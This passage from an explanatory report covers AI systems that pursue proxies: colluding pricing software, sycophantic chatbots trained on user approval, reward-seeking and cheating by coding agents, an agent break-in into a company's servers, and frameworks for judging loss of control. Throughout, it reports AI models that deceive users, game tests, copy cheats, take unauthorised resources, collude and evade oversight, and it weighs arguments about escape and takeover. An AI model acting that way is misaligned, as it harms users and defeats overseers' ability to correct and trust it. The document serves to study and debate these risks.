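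In the first version of their paper, from 2020, adopting the software raised a station's profit margin by about 9% on average, but only if it had a competitor nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins changed little if only one adopted it, but rose by about 28% if both did. The increase began roughly a year after the second station switched.

This is what one would expect if the programs had gradually learned not to undercut each other, which can only happen when competing stations both use one. But nobody outside the companies has seen how the software works. Two stations may have bought it from the same supplier, who could have built in a rule against starting price wars. In that case, the high prices would be designed.

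Economists noticed the rise about three years after the software arrived, and their paper didn't change prices. A regulator who wanted to act would first have had to find out which stations used the software and how it worked. American prosecutors had an easier task with RealPage, because they could point to the confidential data that competing landlords had shared.

Newer programs need much less practice. Sara Fish and two co-authors set prices with language models, which already know a good deal about business. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they believed theirs was the first experiment on whether such models would collude without being told to. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, and their written plans often mentioned wanting to avoid a price war. Small differences in the instructions had a large effect. Prices were lower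 when the instructions added that undercutting a rival usually sells more. A shopkeeper could easily leave out such a sentence without realising it mattered.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a reason to expect less collusion in real markets than in these experiments. Most studies have used identical or nearly identical programs, while real sellers differ in what they know and how patient they are. In the earlier example of two shops, each earns 10 a week at the high price and 6 at the low one, or 14 in a week when it undercuts its rival. Suppose that the rival then charges the low price permanently, and that each program gives each week's profit a fraction *d* of the weight it gives the previous week's.

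Keeping the high price is worth 10/(1 − *d*), and undercutting is worth 14 + 6*d*/(1 − *d*). The two are equal when *d* is one half. A program that values next week's profit at less than half of this week's will undercut even a patient rival, so one impatient seller is enough to bring prices down. This is reassuring for a street with many kinds of shop, but less so if most of them rent their pricing from the same few AI companies, because their programs may then all be patient.

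A platform and the sellers it hosts might also behave as if they were coordinating. *Institutional AI* describes 2026 work by Affonso on markets where AI agents shop for people. The sellers and the platform can each learn independently to exploit the same weaknesses in those agents, which leaves shoppers worse off even though nobody agreed to this.

### Chatbots trained on approval

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Among other changes to its training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The goal was a more useful assistant, and approval was one of the proxies for usefulness.

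The new version was too agreeable, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem. OpenAI published no figures on how many of them the update affected or how.

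Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the automated test results looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI later said that launching the model was "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up buttons that had helped to cause it.

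By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The episode lasted less than a week, compared with more than two and a half years for Facebook's angry emoji.

OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later it wrote that several changes, including ones to the model's memory and to how recent its information was, had each looked fine alone. It said that together they had probably weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up data had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI hasn't published a test in which it removed one change at a time, so it isn't known exactly how much the proxy contributed.

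Sycophancy persisted after that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. When people asked for everyday advice, the models endorsed their past or planned actions about 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

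They then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic answers more and were keener to use the chatbot again. The researchers measured intentions after a single conversation, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's friendships suffered. But if users prefer answers that harm them, a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval has a reason to keep producing such answers.

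Some sycophancy, however, may have nothing to do with approval. A language model first learns to predict human writing, and developers then train it to be an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from before and after this second stage. When a question included somebody's wrong answer, even the models that had only learned to predict text shifted towards it, and they shifted more if the answer came from a professor than from an unreliable person. They presumably learned this from the way people write.

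The results were different when a user simply replied that the answer didn't seem right. The early models mostly stuck to their answers, but every later version gave up correct answers more often than the early model it came from. So the second stage of training does seem to teach models to back down. It isn't certain that approval is responsible, because this stage also includes imitating sample answers. The models were quite small, and the questions were multiple-choice.

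To isolate the effect of approval, researchers need to train a model on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users, most of them played by another language model. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking failed. Users gave bad ratings when told about the failure, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

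In another setting, users came to the chatbot for something like therapy. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but 2% were gullible or overdependent and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, and it gave sensible advice to the 98% while encouraging the others to do things like take drugs. A random sample of its conversations would have looked fine to anyone who checked. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference from the original model.

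The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful advice but made the chatbot look better on standard tests. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. The chatbots needed no long-range planning to learn these behaviours, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not increase. However, Williams and colleagues had picked settings where they expected trouble, and the feedback was simulated.

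People who talk to Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so about once in every thousand replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a program to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward. They made three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted alongside helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned real users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million messages.

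| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

A Meta chatbot trained on users' heart reactions learned to say "bye" whether or not the conversation was over, which nobody at Meta wanted. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to have one. One user who typed gibberish several times got a cheerful farewell each time. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

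The goodbyes were easy to spot, but they explain only a little of the increase in hearts. Out of 10,000 replies, the aggressive version produced about 208 more containing "bye" than the baseline did. If each had an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart, they would add about 0.2 hearts, while the actual increase was 2.8. Most of the rest probably came from a general change in tone. The chatbot had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the biggest gains were in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The change in tone might simply have made the chatbot nicer, or it might be a mild form of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

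Han and colleagues noticed the goodbyes by reading conversations, and found that putting a lower weight on hearts limited them. They consider a complete fix an open problem. They also point out that it is hard to know what a model has learned from a reward that millions of users define and no researcher wrote down.

### Where a discovered strategy is best shown

Meta's chatbot is the best example of a discovered strategy among real users. The versions differed in one respect, the unwanted behaviour grew as the weight on the proxy grew, and the reason can be found in the training data. The behaviour did almost no harm, however. The GPT-4o update did more damage, and the same mechanism was probably a major cause, but the evidence is weaker because there was no comparison like Meta's. The experiment with vulnerable users shows how harmful a discovered strategy could become, though only in a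 simulation.

The evidence on prices ranks second. Calvano's programs are a clearer example of software discovering a strategy than the chatbots are, because the forced price cut revealed how the strategy worked, but no customer paid those prices. German drivers did pay more, and the long delay before margins rose suggests that the software was learning, but a supplier's design could have had a similar result.

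Feeds are a distant third, despite the attention they have had. Researchers have shown that rankings amplify hostile posts and that a ranked feed can shift opinions, sometimes in ways that turning off the ranking doesn't undo. They haven't shown that any feed learned to change people because that raised its score on the proxy. At Facebook, staff knew about the harm and the company kept most of the proxy anyway, so the harm was an accepted effect.

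The hospital program ranks last because it had no strategy to discover, yet it provides some of the best evidence of harm. People who blame companies for their proxies have a strong case there and at Facebook. Their case is weaker for the goodbyes from Meta's chatbot, which no manager chose, although managers did choose hearts as the proxy.

A platform could settle the question about feeds by training two recommenders and comparing what they recommend. One would be trained on what users actually clicked over several months, and the other on what a fixed model of their original tastes predicted they would click. Even if that model were imperfect, the comparison would be far better evidence than outsiders can collect with a browser extension.

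## Whether pursuing a proxy leads on to takeover

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often because goodbyes received hearts. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in took over another company's servers to try to pass a test. Some researchers see strategies like the agents' as an early stage of takeover. Others think a system pursuing a score is a separate and more limited danger, even when it does a lot of damage. If the first group is right, people who hold the strict view of loss of control should worry about cheating on tests, because the same behaviour could later leave people unable to switch a system off.

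The argument is mostly about reward-seeking, or working out what will score well and acting on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A program that steered a boat in circles in a video game because circling earned points was hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A language model that could rig a test of its code, but doesn't because it expects a grader to catch it, is seeking reward without hacking it, and it will behave well only while it expects cheating to be caught.

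"Seeking" here describes a pattern of behaviour. Under the definition in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a system has a motivation if it tends to choose actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. It can have a motivation without having a coherent long-term goal.

### Why a stronger score-seeker might seek power

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that future systems trained like the leading models of the time could learn to deceive people for higher reward and could seek power in pursuit of unintended goals.

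A simpler version of the argument doesn't require the agent to acquire a new goal. Suppose an agent that seeks only a high score has a 20% chance of solving a task honestly. It could instead try to take control of the program that scores it, but if it fails, the operator stops it and it scores nothing. The agent does better by working honestly if the attempt has a 5% chance of success, but by attacking the scorer if the chance is 90%.

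Resources and freedom from interruption help in a similar way. If extra computing power raised the agent's chance of an honest pass from 20% to 40%, taking it without permission would improve the agent's overall chance of passing if the risk of being stopped was below one half. If the operator ended half of all runs early, an agent that could prevent this would double its chance of passing. A system that optimises a score can therefore have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown as Russell's coffee-fetching machine.

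The example also shows a weakness in the argument. If the stronger agent could solve the task honestly 95% of the time, it would have no reason to attack the scorer. Greater ability makes both honest work and cheating easier. The incentive to cheat is therefore greatest on tasks near or beyond the limit of what a system can do, though developers keep setting harder tasks.

### A score now and nothing afterwards

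Critics of the continuity argument point out that a takeover takes time, and that a system seeking a score on its present task gains nothing from what happens later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a system that chooses whatever brings more reward in the current episode (one attempt at a task during training).

Such a system would have no reason to behave well for years while it gained power, as the system in a takeover scenario might. If it can cheat today, it gains nothing by waiting, so it will probably cheat while it is still weak and give itself away. Several such systems would also have no shared goal, since each would seek only its own score. An operator might even get one to report another by offering it a reward.

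The July agents' written reasoning revealed what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents showed little interest in disguising it, even though a scorer with full access to their records could have read it. But the agents did work together, and none of them reported the others.

A system with a limited motive may also develop a more ambitious one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the possibility that one copy of a system could take up an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task. That copy could then pass the goal to other copies through shared memory or records, so this might have to happen only once.

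Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that one system may seek its grader's approval as an end in itself, while another seeks it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The two can behave alike as long as someone is grading them. People could therefore be sure that a system was seeking a good score and still not know what it would do once the score no longer mattered.

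### Whether training produces score-seekers

The continuity argument depends on the assumption that training can make a system seek reward in general, rather than only teach it a separate trick for each task. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a training run that included no safety training.

A model that follows its developer's preferences and one that follows its grader's behave alike when those preferences agree, so the researchers made them conflict. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained copies of each version on them. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader preferred one style of quotation mark in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the other. A second set reversed the preferences. A version whose copies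 used the grader's preferred style in both cases was following the grader. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might have recognised such instructions as a test.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences influenced the latest version of the model more than the earliest. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law, the results changed much less during training. So the model hadn't just become more responsive to authority of any kind.

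In a more serious version, honesty conflicted with finishing the task in the documents. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing its work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
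| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was mostly honest or mostly dishonest depending on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

These models were unfinished, and safety training might have changed the result. The increase was also uncertain on two of the four main coding evaluations. On 4 December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, did not find the effect. Olmo 3 has probably had much less of this training than o3, so the two results may be compatible. However, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training still comes mainly from one run at one company.

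More varied training might also favour reward-seeking over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. Such a trick can be rewarded in only 100 of them, while reward-seeking can be rewarded in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can be rewarded in only ten attempts, and reward-seeking still in all 1,000.

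*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for such pressures. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. In an earlier, simpler model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could dominate after training even if it was very rare at the start, as long as the training was varied enough.

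But training on varied tasks favours anything that works across many of them, including ordinary skill and a habit of doing what the developer wants. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, a skill that generalises well without involving reward-seeking. Training favours reward-seeking over honestly doing what the developer wants only where the grader rewards something the developer did not intend. Better graders should therefore reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking, but they might not remove the habit from a model that already has it.

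Training a model to cheat seems to make it follow graders more closely. Højmark and colleagues compared two open models with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained the same two models to cheat and looked for worse behaviour. The models acquired a wide range of cheats and "some light drive" to use them. They also cheated in some new settings, including a chess test, but sometimes ignored shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers. This behaviour falls far short of pursuing power to protect a score. However, Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which learning to cheat made models behave worse in unrelated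 settings, so the outcome may depend on how models are trained.

### What agents did inside four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents that companies were using, whereas laboratory studies can show what training might produce. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

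The agents' motive was mainly to finish a task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. The companies report much lower rates of cheating. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to how hard the tasks were, which fits the idea that score-seekers cheat mostly at the limit of their ability.

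In another case, the same model had to use an older AI model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It noted that the scorer checked only the results, searched online for a free model and used that instead. This is a very small example of the argument about resources, since agents often work under limits on computing power and getting more can help them finish.

80,000 Hours also describes rogue deployments as a way for models to pursue "their own independent goals". This description goes beyond its examples, in which the agents were trying to complete assigned work. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

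This is probably the best evidence against continuity, because METR found plenty of cheating and looked for the next step without finding it. But any company could have withdrawn from the exercise without explanation, and each could redact its own information. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also found that agents were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth than at engineering, so they might have been unable to seek lasting power even if they were inclined to.

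Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties associated with power-seeking systems. They judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Three of them scored every study separately and settled differences by majority vote.

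They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the properties: agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception. Two studies of whether systems can copy themselves without help gave opposing results. The evidence on whether models understand their own situation was slightly against the property. The overall rating for loss of control was also "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

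None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its findings would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues covered models only up to mid-2025. They also left out passive loss of control, so their review does not address gradual disempowerment. The rating for situational understanding already looks out of date, since the July agents read a paper about their own test and planned around the test's scorer. The break-in was also an unstaged case of agents cheating against real companies, which the laboratory studies lacked.

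### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

Whether one ambitious copy could influence the rest depends on how readily agents adopt each other's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this for cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that passed the faulty test.

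| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. Seeing a cheat gave agents a working method and a sign that cheating was acceptable. When Vaid told agents working alone, with no example to copy, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

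Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. A single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% by that point.

Cheating can spread quickly through a group, as it did in July, but it did not last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Redwood Research's scenario requires a goal that survives such a handover, but these agents mostly passed on a way to get through one test.

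The behaviour also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Training may explain part of this, which would mean that making models more capable does not inevitably lead to cheating. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so a model that doesn't copy cheats in one setting may do so in another.

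### More than halfway, or cheating on a test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, gave the boldest estimate of how close the break-in came to a takeover. In Planned Obsolescence in August, she wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route in which agents first take over the AI company itself.

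Cotra was comparing the agents' motives and achievements with those a takeover would need, not giving a 50% probability of takeover. She thought that one more jump of this size could make agents try hard to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, and that they would probably be able to do so within six months. Such a group might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security, while staff handed more and more work to AI. She did not predict that all of this would happen within six months.

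In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra explained why the agents' motives worried her. A typical reward hack had once lasted minutes, and the most ambitious in the spring METR report lasted hours. The July agents worked for days on projects that might have taken weeks. They also tried to improve their internet access before they had a precise plan for it, because it might be useful in general. Some took risks for other agents with no benefit to themselves.

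People who, like Woodward, see the incident as cheating on a test can accept all of this. Every project that Wijk and colleagues describe in detail can be traced to the scorer or the tasks. Cotra said that the investigators had found no particular evidence that the hacking theme caused the misconduct, and that the impossibility of the tasks was clearly more important. She mentioned another case, described by OpenAI, in which an agent given an impossible biology task also broke out of its environment and cheated. If impossible tasks are the main cause, developers could prevent much of the misconduct by removing them, though customers will sometimes set such tasks without knowing it.

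A weaker version of this reading is that the models were only acting out stories. One social media user told Platformer that the model "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". That may help explain where the agents' ideas came from, but it is no reason to think they would stop at a test.

The July agents also do not quite fit the critics' picture of a system that cares only about getting reward now. They were taking a test after training, so a high score could not have brought them any reward. Cotra's explanation is that developers would reject a model that tried only during training, because it would be useless to customers. Training therefore selects models that keep trying when no reward is available. This makes it less safe to assume that models will stop seeking high scores once they stop receiving rewards.

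Helping other agents is harder to explain as reward-seeking, and Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the o3 study, agreed that it complicates that account. He noted that the models in that study had almost certainly not been trained to work with other agents, while newer ones presumably had. This fits OpenAI's own explanation. An agent with a habit of collaborating could work on a group's long project even if its own aim went no further than its test.

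Something like this seems to have happened. As Cotra reads OpenAI's account, agents running on a different model found the earlier agents' messages on 19 July, built on their work and finished a project that the first group could not complete. A shared record can keep a project going after the agents that began it have stopped, which is the most serious problem for the argument that short-lived aims make a takeover impossible.

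Even so, "more than 50%" makes Cotra's estimate look like a measurement. The agents had cooperated, planned for days and gained control of real systems. Nobody has shown that they tried to hide from people, resisted shutdown for its own sake, or wanted anything beyond a passing score. The estimate is reasonable if those further steps follow easily from greater ability. But if they require a different kind of motive, what the agents did may not have been progress towards takeover.

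### Observations that would favour each side

Agents' behaviour after they reach their target score would be good evidence. Suppose an agent takes extra computing power to pass a test, and the operator then tells it that it has passed and that nothing more will be graded. If it stops and gives up the extra computing power, the critics' account looks right. If agents often kept the resources, took more, or resisted being switched off, the continuity argument would be much stronger.

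Nobody can run this experiment on the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI has shut it down. The scope of the outside investigation also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Researchers would have to use newer models and vary one thing at a time, such as whether the task is possible or whether other agents are present.

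METR planned to repeat its assessment of AI companies in late 2026. The results would favour continuity if they showed agents gathering resources unconnected with any assigned task, or keeping a project secret from staff across many tasks. More frequent and skilful cheating of the familiar kind would not favour it. If agents became much better at planning and stealth but still used those abilities only to finish their assigned work, that would favour the critics, because METR could no longer attribute the absence of power-seeking to incompetence.

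Højmark's method could test an earlier step in the argument. If fully trained models from several companies followed their graders more closely as training continued, the result for o3 would seem less peculiar to one training run. More failures like the one with Olmo 3 would suggest that reward-seeking is a fault of some training methods, which developers could avoid.

Evidence against continuity will build up more slowly than evidence for it. One well-documented case of an agent seeking lasting power for itself in ordinary use would change many minds. A hundred cases of agents that cheated and then stopped would be weaker evidence, because one of those agents might have been waiting for a chance to seek power. Uuk and colleagues write that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without creating the danger they are trying to measure.

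## Tests for deciding whether a system is out of human control

It may take years to find out whether score-seeking leads to takeover, but courts, regulators and companies have to decide about particular systems now. People who disagree about what "loss of control" means can still agree on relevant facts, such as how long a harm went unnoticed and who could have stopped it. Safety engineers and philosophers have each developed a method for finding such facts.

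### Accidents as failures in a control loop

A cook heating milk watches the pan and turns down the gas when the milk starts to rise. She is the controller, turning the knob is her action, and what she sees is her feedback. She also needs a correct picture of the process, which includes knowing that milk rises suddenly. The milk may boil over because the knob sticks, she is looking away, or she thinks the pan contains water.

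The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP, an approach that treats accidents in general this way. In STAMP, an accident is a failure to keep a process within safe limits, whereas engineers had traditionally looked for the part that broke. Such a failure can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. Engineers use a procedure called STPA to look for these failures in advance.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to systems that contain AI. An analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws the control loop and looks for four kinds of unsafe action. The controller may fail to act when it should, act in a way that creates a danger, act at the wrong time, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon. The analyst then works out what could cause each one.

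OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in arguably includes all four. Staff let a test continue after the alert in June. They had deliberately left off safeguards. They began stopping the agents on 19 July, days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. And after taking down the agents' message board in early July, they resumed testing before they understood what it had been. They made this last mistake because they misunderstood the process and still thought the agents were working separately. More alerts might not have helped much while they believed that.

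A proxy can also mislead people about what a system is optimising. Barrett and colleagues describe a controller who believes that a system optimises one thing when it optimises something slightly different, and whose tests don't reveal the difference. This fits the hospital program that ranked patients by cost, which looked fair to anyone who checked it against costs alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program's developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy hid it.

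In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to study coding agents in an imaginary AI company based on real companies' public documents. They define loss of control as people's inability to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the agents do in time to prevent serious harm. In one scenario, an agent stops when the safety team orders it to, but it has already done the damage. The warning may have sat in a queue, or the company may have taken too long to approve the shutdown.

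The material reviewed included a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. If an agent needs ten minutes to copy a set of passwords, a monitor that slow can report the theft but can't prevent it. The documents also named someone who could widen an agent's use but nobody who could narrow it, although companies may have such a person and not say so.

Critics of STPA object that it depends on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly draw different loops and find different dangers, but say that the method lets others check those judgements. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, replies that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are scarce, because numerical estimates can fail for events that have never happened.

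For side effects, the list of losses is a bigger problem. Carlucci and colleagues wrote theirs from the developer's point of view. A social media company that did the same might list outages and stolen data but not angrier users, and could then complete the analysis perfectly without considering that harm. Kroll and colleagues, who favour this general approach to safety, warn that organisations can also treat risk management as an end in itself.

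Barrett and colleagues also note that their work covers only a human controller and a system already in use. It leaves out interactions between AI agents, which were central to the July break-in. They leave open whether the method could work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no loop could control such a system, the analysis might at least show its designers that they shouldn't build it.

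### Tracking people's reasons and tracing responsibility

The philosophical method came out of a debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had worked out exactly what this meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out that it had to mean more than having a person present, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on hardly controls the process. They proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

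A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies fails this test. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The hospital program made a similar mistake when it treated low spending as a sign of good health.

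The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and why others might hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

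A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon to carry out an unlawful attack controls it and is culpable for that reason. By the same argument, a feed that makes its users angry is under control if its managers understand why it does so and want the clicks. This supports the view that the company is in control, if the managers' reasons are the relevant ones.

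Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, sees a main difficulty in deciding whose reasons a system should track and how to weigh them. One proposal is to track only good reasons. Kozlovski objects that a gambling addict might tell his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. A feed's designers face the same problem when Bob, whom a feed turned into a conspiracy theorist, asks for more conspiracy videos.

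Even when people agree on which reasons matter, the reasons may not point to one answer. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, yet they aren't equally good in the way that two identical coins are. If there is no single answer, a system can't reach one by tracking the balance of reasons. Kozlovski also notes that the tracing condition leaves "understand" vague. Many people at an AI company could meet the condition if understanding means knowing how a system usually behaves, but perhaps nobody could if it means knowing how a large language model arrives at its answers.

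Agents make both conditions harder to meet, because a person who had to approve every step would gain little from using one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people set rules in advance, including when an agent must stop and ask, and then inspect its work and revise the rules. The paper also distinguishes a person's immediate reasons from the plans and values behind them. A self-driving car may brake and change lanes perfectly but fail to follow its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The July agents likewise pursued the immediate aim, getting a flag accepted, in a way that defeated the purpose of the test.

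Baum and colleagues argue that someone who had the chance to take precautions must answer for the result even if they were not at fault. The makers of the imaginary email assistant, who missed the harm despite yearly surveys, would therefore owe their users an explanation, though perhaps not an apology for carelessness.

Tracing responsibility can lead to blaming whoever was nearest. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the car's software had also failed to recognise her. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a larger system in this way. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), it makes sense to hold a person responsible only if they have authority to halt the action, access to the relevant information,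 tools to change what is happening, and time to use them.

### Eight questions

These methods and the four views of control suggest eight questions to ask about any system that optimises a proxy.

1. Whose control is in question, and over what? As Chin and colleagues argue, one party can lose control while another keeps it.
2. Did someone choose the effect, did someone accept it, did the system discover it, or was it only a by-product?
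3. Would anyone notice in time? The time needed to notice, decide and act has to be shorter than the time the system needs to do serious harm.
4. Can someone stop it? They need the authority, information, tools and time to do so.
5. Do they stop it?
6. Does stopping it undo the harm?
7. Does the system work against correction, for example by hiding what it does or getting round a block?
8. How severe is the harm, and how many people does it affect?

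The order of the questions matters because the answer to the first determines who "someone" is in the others. Severity comes last because a large harm doesn't show that anyone has lost control, though it affects how urgently people should respond.

| | German petrol prices | Hospital ranking | Facebook's feed | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what | What drivers pay | Who gets extra care | What users see | Honesty of advice | Agents' actions; Hugging Face's servers |
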